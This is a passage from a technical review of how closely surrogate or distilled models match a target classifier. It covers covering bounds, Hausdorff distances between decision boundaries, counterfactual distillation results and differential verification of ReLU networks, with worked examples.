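|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ γ_m̃‖x − w‖ + |m̃(w) − 0.5|.

The right-hand side contains neither the target's constant nor its output at w. Suppose a provider returns (0.25, 0.6), where the target outputs 0.599, and the surrogate, with logit 4x₂ − 2.4, outputs 0.5. The mismatch is 0.099. At the boundary point (0.25, 0.5), the general formula gives 0.2 + 0.099, or about 0.30, while the formula for the boundary gives 0.1. The true deviation is 0.099. The distance ‖x − w‖ already accounts for the effect of using a point beyond the boundary, so there is no need to add it again.

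Outsiders can evaluate this version at a known boundary point without seeing the target's probabilities. They need the surrogate, the position of the counterfactual and the distance between the two points. If every point on the target's boundary is within δ of some counterfactual, and the surrogate's output at each counterfactual is within 0.02 of 0.5, then the surrogate's output on the boundary is within γ_m̃ δ + 0.02 of 0.5.

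### Inputs away from the boundary

Few applicants are exactly on the decision boundary. For an input at a distance t from it, the nearest boundary point is within δ of some counterfactual, so that counterfactual is at most δ + t from the input. If the counterfactuals lie on the boundary and the surrogate matches the target there, the surrogate's output differs from 0.5 by at most γ_m̃(δ + t). The target's differs from 0.5 by at most γ_m t, because the target only has to change from the boundary to the input. Together,

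|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ γ_m̃(δ + t) + γ_m t.

This bound is γ_m δ smaller than the direct bound, (γ_m + γ_m̃)(δ + t). In the two-region example, nine evenly spaced counterfactuals form a cover with δ of about 0.07. For a surrogate with a Lipschitz constant of 1.41, the deviation is at most 0.1 on the boundary and at most 0.24 for applicants within 0.05 of it.

The actual deviation may be much smaller than the bound, because the two outputs usually rise together on the approved side and fall together on the refused side. For example, at (0.25, 0.6) the target and the linear surrogate with slope (2, 4) both have a logit of 0.4. The matched counterfactual at (0.25, 0.5) is 0.1 away, so the direct bound is 0.21, although the deviation is zero.

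When t is greater than zero, the bound again depends on the target's Lipschitz constant. An outsider who can only query the target must therefore assume a limit on its slope, or get one from its owner, to extend the guarantee to applicants on either side of the boundary.

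## The boundary-distance view: measure how far apart the decision boundaries lie

Many users of a surrogate mainly want to know where approval turns into refusal, not whether an approved applicant's output is 0.7 or 0.9. For them, the natural guarantee is a limit on the distance between the two models' decision boundaries. This limit need not depend on how steep the models are. The surrogate whose logit is ten times the target's had a covering bound of 5.0 because of its steepness, but its boundary is the same as the target's, so the distance between them is zero.

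### Measuring the distance

Let M be the target's boundary, M̃ the surrogate's, and dist(a, M̃) the distance from a point a to the nearest point of M̃. With a ranging over M and b over M̃, the Hausdorff distance is

H(M, M̃) = max{ max over a of dist(a, M̃), max over b of dist(b, M) }.

Both directions are necessary because if the surrogate's boundary contained all of the target's boundary plus an extra piece elsewhere, every distance measured from M would be zero.

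In the two-region example, the boundary of the linear surrogate with logit 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 crosses the unit square from (0, 0.625) to (1, 0.125). Within the square, its Hausdorff distance from the target's boundary is 0.125, which is the gap between the two boundaries at the left and right edges. At the bend in the target's boundary, the gap is about 0.112. Without the restriction to the square, the distance would be infinite, because to the left of the square the target's boundary stays level while the surrogate's keeps rising. Hamman and colleagues also measure distances within a bounded region, such as the one that contains the data.

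The Hausdorff distance is large for the flat surrogate that scored well under the covering bound. That surrogate outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its boundary is the whole square, including the corner (1, 1), which is 0.71 from the nearest point of the target's boundary.

A small Hausdorff distance between the boundaries also limits where the decisions can differ. If the distance is at most h, no applicant farther than h from the target's boundary can lie on the surrogate's boundary, so neither model changes its decision within a connected set of such applicants. If the models agree on one applicant in each of these sets, they agree on all of them, and every disagreement lies within h of the target's boundary. Checking one applicant per set is necessary because a model like 1 − m has a boundary distance of zero from m but makes the opposite decisions. For the linear surrogate, the band within 0.125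 of the target's boundary fills about 29% of the square, and the models disagree on about 6% of it.

### The theorem and its proof

Hamman and colleagues prove a bound on the Hausdorff distance from pairs of inputs, each consisting of an ordinary input and a counterfactual for it. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The two inputs in each pair are at most α apart.
2. The target and the surrogate have equal outputs at both inputs in each pair.
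3. Every point of the target's boundary is within ε of a point where that boundary crosses the segment joining some pair. The same holds for the surrogate's boundary and its own crossing points.

The Hausdorff distance is then at most α + ε. (Here ε measures how well the crossings are spread, and has nothing to do with the grid cells of the earlier theorems.)

The proof starts with a single pair of inputs, one that the target refuses and one that it approves. The target's output changes continuously along the segment between them, so it must equal 0.5 at some point p on the segment. The surrogate has the same outputs at the two ends, so its output must also equal 0.5 at some point q on the segment. The segment is no longer than α, so ‖p − q‖ ≤ α.

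Now take any point a on the target's boundary. By the third condition, some pair has a crossing point p within ε of a. The triangle inequality gives

‖a − q‖ ≤ ‖a − p‖ + ‖p − q‖ ≤ ε + α,

so the surrogate's boundary comes within α + ε of a. Starting from a point b on the surrogate's boundary and exchanging the roles of p and q gives the same limit in the other direction.

The second condition is stronger than the proof needs. If the surrogate makes the same decisions as the target at both ends of the segment, its decision boundary must cross the segment, whatever its exact outputs. *CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) restates the theorem for question answering and accordingly requires only that the two models give the same answers. An engineer can therefore check each pair directly and discard those on which the models disagree, though this may increase ε.

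The linear surrogate has the same outputs as the target at (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and at (0.75, 0.15) and (0.75, 0.35). The points in each pair are 0.2 apart, and both boundaries cross the segments between them at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). The point farthest from a crossing is the corner (1, 0), so ε is about 0.354 and the theorem's bound is 0.554. The true distance is 0.125. Part of the excess comes from α, which allows for a gap between p and q that doesn't exist here. Whenever a counterfactual lies on the target's boundary and the surrogate also outputs 0.5 there, p and q coincide and α can be removed from the bound. In this example, that reduces the bound to 0.354.

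Closest counterfactuals tighten the bound a little even when the surrogate doesn't match them exactly. In a ReLU network, the segment from an applicant to the closest counterfactual is perpendicular to the face it reaches. If a is on the same face, the steps from a to p and from p to q are at right angles, so the distance from a to q is at most √(α² + ε²). With α and ε both 0.1, the surrogate's boundary must come within 0.141 of a instead of 0.2.

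α is usually much easier to reduce than ε. An engineer who can query the teacher can test the midpoint of a pair and keep the half whose ends receive different decisions. Ten such steps make the pair about 1,000 times shorter, provided the student's decisions match the teacher's at the new ends. But reducing ε requires new pairs all along the boundary.

### Pieces of boundary that no pair crosses

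The third condition is reasonable for the target's boundary, where it plays the same role as a δ-cover. For the surrogate's boundary, however, it assumes much of the theorem's conclusion. Every pair straddles the target's boundary, so if each point of the surrogate's boundary must be near a pair, no part of the surrogate's boundary can be far from the target's.

Such pieces can exist. Suppose a surrogate of the two-region network has the logit

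ℓ(x) − 4 ReLU(1 − 10(|x₁ − 0.8| + |x₂ − 0.8|)).

At (0.8, 0.8), the target's logit is 2.4 and the surrogate's is −1.6, so the surrogate refuses an island of applicants whom the target approves. The island covers 0.3% of the square. The two models are identical outside the island and its immediate surroundings, so they agree on every pair near the target's boundary, and checking pairs there would not detect the error, however closely they were spaced. But the island's edge is part of the surrogate's boundary, and the farthest point on that edge is about 0.45 from the target's boundary.

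This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no pair crosses the edge of the island, so ε has to be large. But someone who checked the spread only along the target's boundary would get a bound that is far too small. They could still conclude that every point of the target's boundary is near the surrogate's boundary.

Whoever trained the surrogate can sometimes close this gap. If it is a small ReLU network with known weights, they can list all the flat pieces of its boundary, as the PICE algorithm does, and measure how far each is from the nearest pair. They can also limit the surrogate's slope, which keeps its boundary away from inputs that it clearly approves. The island above requires a slope about 11 times the target's steepest, so a modest limit would exclude it. However, limiting the slope brings back the Lipschitz constants that the boundary-distance view was supposed to avoid.

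### How much a boundary point can teach

The theorem assumes the student already agrees with the teacher on the pairs. Hamman and colleagues give a separate, statistical argument for why counterfactuals should help a student learn. Suppose the teacher and student are both logistic regressions, so the logit is θ·z, where z is the list of features with a 1 added for the constant. Each training label y is 1 with the teacher's probability p, and 0 otherwise.

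The Fisher information measures how precisely such labels determine θ. The gradient of the log-likelihood is (y − p)z, and the variance of y is p(1 − p), so one input contributes

p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest on the decision boundary, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, so a boundary point would count as much as about five such inputs if z zᵀ were the same. Hamman and colleagues assume that z zᵀ is about the same on average for counterfactuals and ordinary inputs, and conclude that replacing half of the ordinary inputs with counterfactuals reduces the expected squared error in θ.

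That assumption can't be quite right for points on the boundary, where θ·z is zero. The information about the overall scale of θ is proportional to p(1 − p)(θ·z)², so it is also zero there. Labels collected on the boundary are good for locating it but can't be used to estimate how steeply the logit rises on either side.

Statisticians who design experiments have long had to balance these two needs. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, consider designs that maximize the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. For logistic regression with one feature, the best design puts half of the observations at p = 0.176 and half at p = 0.824, and none on the boundary. The table compares this design with alternatives by their measure of efficiency. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations for the same precision.

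| Logits at which labels are collected | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Half at −1.54, half at 1.54 (the best design) | 100% |
| Half at −0.1, half at 0.1 | 11% |
| Half at −4, half at 4 | 32% |
| Half at 0, a quarter each at −4 and 4 | 61% |

Points very close to the boundary are the worst choice in this table when used alone, but mixing them with distant points works better than using only distant points. With two features, boundary points can also be part of the best design, since they can differ from one another along the boundary. One of Atkinson and Woods's optimal designs puts 52% of the observations at two opposite ends of the boundary and the rest at points where the probability is 0.146 or 0.854.

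### Distillation with counterfactual pairs

Using boundary points in distillation is an older idea. *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary* (2018) added inputs altered to lie near the teacher's boundary, and this helped more when there was less training data. Inputs altered with random noise also helped somewhat, so being near the boundary probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement.

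Hamman and colleagues first tested their method, CoD, on the two-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The teacher had two hidden layers of 64 units, and each student had one of 16. They trained one student on 20 ordinary points and the other on 10 ordinary points and their 10 counterfactuals. In their plots, the second student's boundary follows the teacher's more closely, but they don't report a Hausdorff distance for either student.

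They then distilled language models on six text-classification benchmarks, including the Amazon reviews mentioned earlier, with between 8 and 512 training texts. GPT-4o wrote the counterfactuals, for example by changing "love" to "dislike" in a film review, and the researchers checked that each edit changed the teacher's prediction. CoD again used counterfactuals for half of the total. These are the average accuracies over five runs on IMDB film reviews, using standard distillation with and without CoD:

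| Student | 8 texts, ordinary | 8 texts, CoD | 512 texts, ordinary | 512 texts, CoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-small | 71.4% | 83.5% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 74.3% | 89.3% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.8% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 92.1% |

The gains are large with 8 texts but disappear by 512. IMDB is also one of the benchmarks more favourable to CoD. With 8 tweets from Sentiment140, CoD reduced the Qwen student's accuracy from 58.6% to 55.6%.

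A further test casts some doubt on whether the Fisher-information argument explains the gain from CoD. That argument is about labels of 0 or 1, but distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities. When Hamman and colleagues removed these probabilities on the film-review benchmark SST2, the gain fell from 6.4 percentage points to 0.4 with 32 texts, and from 10.2 to 6.0 with 8 texts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching the teacher's outputs at the pairs, which is closer to the geometric argument.

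However, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* cites earlier findings that students that agree more with their teachers don't necessarily generalise better, so the gains in accuracy need not mean that the boundaries moved closer together.

### When examples near the boundary do harm

Kehelella and Dutta measured agreement with the teacher directly, in a task where the model reads a passage and answers a question about it. A counterfactual here is a minimally edited passage that supports a different answer. They estimated how close an example was to the teacher's boundary from the teacher's margin, which is the gap in log-probability between its two most likely tokens, averaged over the positions in the answer.

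They sorted the examples in five datasets into three groups by margin and distilled a student on 100 examples from each group, without counterfactuals. Students trained only on the examples nearest the boundary did worse. Their average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 66.0, compared with between 72 and 73 for the other two groups.

Pairing such examples with counterfactuals raised the average F1 agreement between a T5 student with 220 million parameters and a T5 teacher with 770 million from 68.5 to 71.5. The total number of examples was fixed, so the students trained with counterfactuals also saw only half as many of the difficult originals. To separate the effect of adding counterfactuals from that of removing originals, the table groups the published scores by the number of originals. The scores are the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the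 correct one.

| Originals near the boundary | Alone | With as many again | With one counterfactual each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.9 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| 32 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 62.9 |
| 64 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| 128 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 59.5 |

Adding counterfactuals improved the score in every row, but adding more originals near the boundary usually lowered it. The originals are not exactly the same in each column, because Kehelella and Dutta dropped any that they found no valid counterfactual for, but the pattern is fairly clear.

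The baseline was weak, though, because it consisted entirely of the kind of example that distils worst. In the three-group test, 100 ordinary examples from either of the groups farther from the boundary gave an exact-match score of about 67%, higher than any score in the table. The experiments may differ in other ways, but choosing easier examples might have helped more than adding counterfactuals to hard ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning* reports that random subsets do at least as well as carefully selected ones when a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, so a random baseline would have been a useful comparison.

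The two papers' results are compatible because they concern different kinds of closeness. The difficult examples in *CoffeQA* are close to the boundary in that the teacher has low confidence in its answers. A student trained only on such examples gets little information about clear cases, like the statistician who collects labels only at logits of −0.1 and 0.1. The counterfactuals in CoD are close to the original text, but the teacher may have high confidence in its answers for both. For example, "I dislike this movie" is hardly ambiguous. Such a pair gives the student two different decisions and a small change that separates them, so the student learns roughly where the boundary is and which label belongs on each side.

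The student's limited size and the amount of data probably matter too. According to *Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets*, small students can't reproduce the details of the teacher's boundary that hard examples convey, and trying to learn them can push the student's boundary into the wrong class. Park, Yeom and Lee (2026), in *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers*, found that hard images were the most useful when data were plentiful, and easy ones when data were scarce. With little data, choosing images with very similar teacher outputs reduced accuracy by up to 2.1 points compared with random choice, while choosing images with dissimilar outputs raised it by up to 1.2 points. This fits the theorem's requirement that the pairs be well spread, although inputs with similar outputs aren't necessarily close together.

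### What carries over to transformers

The logits of transformers such as DeBERTa, Qwen and T5 are generally not affine within regions, because transformers multiply quantities computed from the input together and apply smooth functions to them. Arguments based on flat faces, such as the one that gave √(α² + ε²), therefore don't directly apply. The α + ε theorem still applies because it requires only that the outputs be continuous. For these models, it measures distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model.

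But most points on the segment between two embeddings don't correspond to any text, so the teacher's and student's outputs may cross 0.5 at different points on that segment even if the models agree on every sentence. In question answering, a third answer may be the most likely one where the original and counterfactual answers are equally probable, so the boundary that Kehelella and Dutta define can pass through points where neither model would give either answer.

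## The verification view: bound the difference between two known networks directly

The covering bound adds the two models' Lipschitz constants because one output might rise while the other falls. A reasonable surrogate mostly changes in the same direction as its target, so the sum is usually far too large. Someone with both sets of weights can bound the difference between the models directly, without counterfactuals.

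### The Lipschitz constant of the difference

Let D(x) = ℓ̃(x) − ℓ(x) be the surrogate's logit minus the target's. Wherever both logits are affine, D is affine too, and its slope is the difference of their slopes. Over a convex set, the Lipschitz constant of D, written γ_D, is the length of the steepest such slope. It can't exceed the sum of the two logits' constants, and it equals the sum only if both networks are at their steepest in the same place and in opposite directions. If the models agree at w, then

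|ℓ̃(x) − ℓ(x)| ≤ γ_D‖x − w‖,

and the probabilities differ by at most a quarter of that.

For the two-region network and the linear surrogate with logit 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5, the slopes are as follows.

| | x₁ < 0.5 | x₁ > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's slope | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Surrogate's slope | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Slope of the difference | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Length of that slope | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the two constants | 8.5 | 10.1 |

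The models agree at (0.25, 0.5), which is 0.25 from the bend at (0.5, 0.5). At the bend, the difference bound is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the true difference between the logits. The summed bound is 2.1.

Even γ_D can give a poor bound. The earlier surrogate has its region border at x₁ = 0.52 instead of 0.50. The slope of D has length 4 in the strip between the two borders and is zero elsewhere, so γ_D is 4. The bound at a distance of 0.25 from a matched point is therefore 1, although the logits never differ by more than 0.08.

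It is therefore better to find the smallest and largest values of D itself. For the linear surrogate, D is 2x₁ − 0.5 on the left and 1.5 − 2x₁ on the right, so it stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The probabilities then differ by at most 0.125 for every applicant in the square, wherever the counterfactuals are. The true maximum is 0.124.

### Why analysing the networks separately fails

In larger networks, D has too many affine pieces to write out. Computing an interval for each network's output and subtracting the intervals can greatly overestimate the range of the difference. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, illustrate this with 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. The functions have output intervals [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting gives [−4.1, 4.1], because the subtraction allows x to be 1 in one function and −1 in the other. The true difference is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1,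 0.1].

Joining the two networks into one that computes their difference makes them share an input, but this doesn't help much if the verifier has to approximate each ReLU separately. Paulsen and colleagues gave two existing verifiers a network joined to an exact copy of itself. One ran for several hours without proving that the outputs were equal, and the other could not prove it in any amount of time. Their own method proved it in less than a second.

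### Carrying the difference from layer to layer

That method, differential verification, pairs each neuron in one network with the corresponding neuron in the other and bounds their difference layer by layer.

1. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero.
2. Suppose the values entering a layer are u in the surrogate and v in the target, with Δ = u − v. If the surrogate's weights and biases are W̃ and b̃ and the target's are W and b, the difference between the weighted sums is W̃Δ + (W̃ − W)v + (b̃ − b). The first term passes on the existing difference, and the other two add whatever this layer contributes.
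3. If z is now the surrogate's weighted sum at a ReLU and Δ is the difference between the two sums, the outputs differ by ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − Δ). This equals Δ if both units are active and 0 if both are inactive. In every other case it lies between 0 and Δ.
4. The last layer gives an interval for D. If the interval is too wide, split the set of inputs and repeat the calculation on each part.

Steps 2 and 3 also require a range for each network's own values, so the method computes three sets of bounds side by side.

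For the earlier surrogate with its border at 0.52, the sum entering the first unit is x₁ − 0.52, compared with x₁ − 0.50 in the original network, so the difference is −0.02 for every input. After the ReLU, the difference lies between −0.02 and 0. The second units are identical and the output weight is 4, so D lies in [−0.08, 0]. This interval is exact and required no splitting. Bounding the two logits separately gives [−2, 3.92] and [−2, 4], and subtracting these intervals gives a much wider range for D, [−6, 5.92].

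The improvement comes from calculating differences before approximation errors build up. In a small example in *NeuroDiff* (2020), analyzing the two networks separately bounds their difference within [−21.83, 21.12], while the differential method bounds it within [−3.11, 2.56]. Paulsen and colleagues proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool they tried proved more than 413.

### Zonotopes

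Intervals also don't record how neurons in the same network depend on each other. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses zonotopes, which write every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1. For example, a feature x₁ between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, so x₁ − x₁ is 0 instead of [−1, 1]. A ReLU whose input could be positive or negative requires an approximation, which adds a new variable for the error.

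In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) compare two identical networks that compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. The second ReLU's input can be positive or negative, so analyzing the networks separately adds an error term of 0.5ε₃′ to one and 0.5ε₃″ to the other. These error variables are independent, so they don't cancel, and the analysis only bounds the difference between the outputs to [−1, 1]. (Their error terms are twice as large as necessary, but even the tightest ones would give [−0.5, 0.5], which doesn't prove that the networks are equal.) The differential zonotope tracks the difference Δ directly. Δ is 0 before the ReLU and therefore 0 after it, which proves that the networks are equal.

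Teuber and colleagues compared handwritten-digit networks with pruned versions of themselves, which had some weights or units removed. For small changes to given images, their tool proved 352 bounds on the output difference, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 175. Without tracking the difference between the networks, the same tool proved only about a fifteenth as many bounds. Tracking the difference did not help prove that two networks always choose the same class, and it slowed those proofs down.

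### Results from 2026

Recent work applies the same idea to one network with two slightly different inputs. This also helps with surrogates, because the covering bound can use a verified limit on how much an output can change near a counterfactual instead of a Lipschitz constant times a distance.

Athavale and colleagues verify that no input classified with high confidence has a close neighbour in a different class. The two inputs now differ, so the difference to be bounded no longer starts at zero. The method represents the pairs of close inputs exactly, using zonotopes with a large part shared by both inputs and a small independent part for each. Athavale and colleagues proved the property over the whole input space in 1.4 seconds for a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. The proof covers changes of up to 0.001 in each reading, on a scale from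 −1 to 1, and confidence above 60%. The earlier tool had only been evaluated on networks with up to 15 ReLUs, and it ran out of memory on this one.

Deeper networks were much harder to verify. A collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 ReLUs took 182 seconds at 99% confidence and almost two hours at 70%. No input to this network was found that reached the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any inputs.

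In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how best to split a problem when the first bound is too loose. They pick a pair of corresponding neurons and consider separately the cases where the difference between them is positive and negative, whereas ExLipBaB splits on whether a single ReLU is active. In a tiny example, splitting on one unit bounded the output difference within [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting on the neuron difference bounded it within [−0.067, 0.15]. The table shows their results on 817 problems, using the better of two variants for splitting on single units.

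| Benchmark | Problems | Solved without splitting | Added by splitting on differences | Added by splitting on single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

The photographs are an exception because of the problems with the smallest input changes, where splitting on differences solved 5 and splitting on single units solved 16. For the largest changes, splitting on differences solved more, 8 compared with 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the exception to the large number of ReLUs in this network that could switch. Their method is also incomplete. Even when Δ is known to be positive, the difference after the ReLU can be anywhere between 0 and Δ, so some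 true properties may remain unproved after any number of splits. The method solved 319 of the 817 problems within the time limits.

The third application compares a network with a deliberate imitation of it. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) consider a service that runs a network on encrypted data. The encryption scheme allows additions and multiplications but not ReLUs, so engineers replace each ReLU with a polynomial. The weights stay the same, so the only new difference each layer introduces is the polynomial's error.

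One of their networks, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, uses data on home-equity credit lines. When the network used ReLUs, they certified that replacing them with polynomials changes the output by at most 0.75. If the output is a logit, this could change a probability by up to 0.19. With GELUs, which are much easier to approximate by polynomials because they are smooth, the certified limit was 0.00000376. These figures exclude noise from the encryption, which was about a billionth in their tests.

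The certified limits became useless for some larger networks. For the larger of two ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, the polynomial version was as accurate as the original, at 76.3%, but the certified limit on their difference was 111, while the original's outputs on the data lay between about −13 and 16. The true difference may be far smaller, but the method couldn't prove a tighter limit.

### When the networks don't match

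In all three comparisons of different networks so far, by Paulsen, Teuber and Kern and their colleagues, one network was made from the other. A surrogate trained from scratch rarely has neurons that correspond to the target's. Suppose a surrogate computes the same function as the two-region network but has its two hidden units in the opposite order. Pairing the units by position gives differences in [−0.5, 1] and [−1, 0.5]. With output weights of 4, plain interval arithmetic then puts D in [−6, 6], the same as analysing the networks separately, although D is zero everywhere. Reordering the units solves the problem here, but independently trained networks may have no good pairing.

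The linear surrogate is an intermediate case. Written with the hidden units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), it has the same shape as the target but different weights. The interval calculation gives [−1.5, 0.5] for D. After one split at x₁ = 0.5, the calculation gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5], on both sides. A larger network can require many splits. Athavale and colleagues needed 168,798 splits for one of the proofs for the collision-avoidance network.

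Teuber and colleagues require the two networks to have the same number of layers, though a narrower layer can be padded with zero-weight units. They also note that the advantage may shrink as the networks' weights differ more. If the student and teacher have different numbers of layers, the remaining option is to join them into one network that computes D and apply a general-purpose verifier or a single-network Lipschitz method. Deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP.

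### What an auditor with both models can do

An auditor who has both networks' weights can certify a limit on the deviation for every possible applicant, including in parts of the input space with no data or counterfactuals. If the limit is false, the verifier may find an applicant for whom the deviation exceeds it, and the auditor can confirm this by running both models on that applicant.

Someone who can only query the target can also find such applicants, but can't prove that none exist, because the target could have a narrow spike between the queried inputs. With both networks' weights, the auditor can prove that a spike of height 1 changes the logit by at most 1, however steep its sides are.

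The outsider could send the surrogate to the target's owner and ask for a certified limit on the difference between the two models' logits. But the answer would tell the outsider far more than the target's Lipschitz constant would. If the owner certifies that the logits never differ by more than 0.5, the outsider knows the target's logit to within 0.5 at every input. An owner who wants to keep the model private might therefore give both models to a trusted auditor and let the auditor report only whether the surrogate is close enough for its purpose.

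## Does a small output deviation mean the same decisions near the boundary?

An auditor who has a certified limit on the deviation knows how far apart the two outputs can be, but not whether the decisions match. If the decision threshold is 0.5, a deviation of 0.1 cannot change the decision for an applicant whose probability is 0.9, but it could reverse the decision for one at 0.55.

### The margin condition

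Suppose that |m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ B. If m(x) is above 0.5 + B, the surrogate's output must also be above 0.5, and if m(x) is below 0.5 − B, the surrogate's output must also be below 0.5. The decisions therefore agree whenever

|m(x) − 0.5| > B.

The left-hand side is the applicant's margin. When the margin is smaller than B, some outputs on the other side of 0.5 are also within B of the target's output, so B alone can't guarantee that the surrogate makes the same decision. On the decision boundary the margin is zero, so no positive B guarantees the same decision there.

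In the two-region example, the target's logit at (0.5, 0.45) is −0.2 and its output is 0.450. The linear surrogate with logit 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 has a logit of 0.3 there and an output of 0.574. The deviation is only 0.124, but the target refuses the applicant and the surrogate approves.

The same argument works for logits and with the models swapped, so an auditor can measure the margin from the surrogate's output instead. The logits of these two models differ by at most 0.5 across the square, so their decisions agree wherever the surrogate's logit is below −0.5 or above 0.5. This guarantees agreement on 75% of the square, though the models actually agree on about 94%.

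A verifier's interval for the difference can be more informative than the largest absolute difference. For the surrogate with its region border at x₁ = 0.52, the surrogate's logit minus the target's lies between −0.08 and 0, so it never approves an applicant whom the target refuses. It can refuse an applicant whom the target approves only if the target's logit is between 0 and 0.08. Such applicants fill 2% of the square, and the surrogate refuses about half of them.

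With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that the label can change only if this gap is at most the change in the leading score plus the largest change in any other score. For two classes this is the same condition as above, since the gap between m and 1 − m is 2|m − 0.5| and both scores change by the same amount.

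Often only an average deviation is available. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) proves a bound that still applies. For any ε > 0, the share of changed decisions is at most the share of inputs within ε of the threshold plus the share whose output changes by more than ε. An average limits the second share only loosely. In the audit of clinical models described at the start, the probabilities differed by at most 0.032 on average, which allows differences above 0.1 for up to 32% of patients.

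The share of inputs with a probability within t of 0.5 depends on the population. Learning theorists often assume that this share is at most a constant times a power of t, and *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) uses such an assumption to bound a classifier's errors. In the two-region example with uniformly random applicants, the share is about 2t, so a deviation of at most 0.02 everywhere can change the decision for at most about 4% of applicants.

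### Two surrogates that match perfectly and fail

The covering bound can't satisfy the margin condition at any input off the boundary unless the surrogate is flat. If w is a counterfactual on the boundary, the target's output at w is 0.5, so the margin at x is at most γ_m‖x − w‖. The covering bound at x is (γ_m + γ_m̃)‖x − w‖, which is larger unless γ_m̃ = 0. The tighter bound for inputs at distance t from the boundary, γ_m̃(δ + t) + γ_m t, has the same problem because the margin there is at most γ_m t.

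No formula based on the corollary's conditions can guarantee the same decisions near the boundary, because two useless surrogates, the constant 0.5 and 1 − m, satisfy those conditions. Both have zero deviation along the whole boundary, but the constant approves the 37.5% of the square that the target refuses, and 1 − m reverses every decision off the boundary.

Dissanayake and Dutta compared outputs because close outputs "would force the decision boundaries to overlap". But even complete overlap doesn't ensure that any of the surrogate's decisions match the target's. If the target is m, a surrogate that outputs 1 − m has the same boundary but makes the opposite decision on every input off the boundary.

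Ordinary labelled inputs rule out both surrogates. A single refused applicant excludes the constant, and any applicant off the boundary excludes 1 − m. But the labelled inputs must come from both sides of the boundary. If ℓ is the target's logit, a surrogate with logit −|ℓ| matches the target on every boundary counterfactual and every refused applicant, but it also refuses everyone the target clearly approves. Dissanayake and Dutta's training procedure includes ordinary labelled inputs from both sides, although their theorem and corollary don't require them.

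The boundary-distance theorem of Hamman and colleagues excludes 1 − m only because it requires matching outputs at both inputs in each pair.

A labelled input also guarantees that the two models agree around it if the surrogate isn't too steep. The closest counterfactual to the refused applicant at (0.25, 0.3) is (0.25, 0.5), so the target refuses everyone within 0.2 of this applicant. The linear surrogate's logit there is −0.8 and its Lipschitz constant is 4.47, so it refuses everyone within 0.8/4.47, or about 0.179. Both models therefore refuse everyone within that smaller distance. This guarantee requires the closest counterfactual but not the target's Lipschitz constant.

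### Why a flat surrogate can look better than it is

Reducing the surrogate's Lipschitz constant tightens the covering bound but can make the position of its boundary much less certain. Suppose the surrogate's output is 0.5 + e at a point on the target's boundary and falls at a rate of s per unit of distance. The output then reaches 0.5, the surrogate's own boundary, after a distance of e/s. A deviation of 0.05 moves the boundary by 0.05 if the slope is 1, but by 0.5 if the slope is 0.1.

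Two surrogates for the left half of the two-region example show the effect. Neither matches the target exactly. In this half, the target approves applicants if x₂ ≥ 0.5, and the only counterfactual is (0.25, 0.5), which is at most 0.25 from any point on the face x₂ = 0.5.

| | Logit 0.4x₂ | Logit 4x₂ − 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the probability | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mismatch at the counterfactual | 0.05 | 0.05 |
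| Covering bound on the face, including the mismatch | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| True deviation on the face | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Surrogate's boundary | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 0.45 |
| Share of decisions that differ in this half | 50% | 5% |

The flat surrogate gets a bound four times smaller and makes ten times as many wrong decisions.

A Lipschitz constant limits the shift from the wrong side. Since the output can't change faster than γ_m̃, the surrogate's boundary must be at least e/γ_m̃ away, but it could be much farther. An upper limit on the distance requires a lower limit on the slope. If the output changes at a rate of at least s on the way to the surrogate's boundary, and the mismatch at each counterfactual is at most η, the shift is at most

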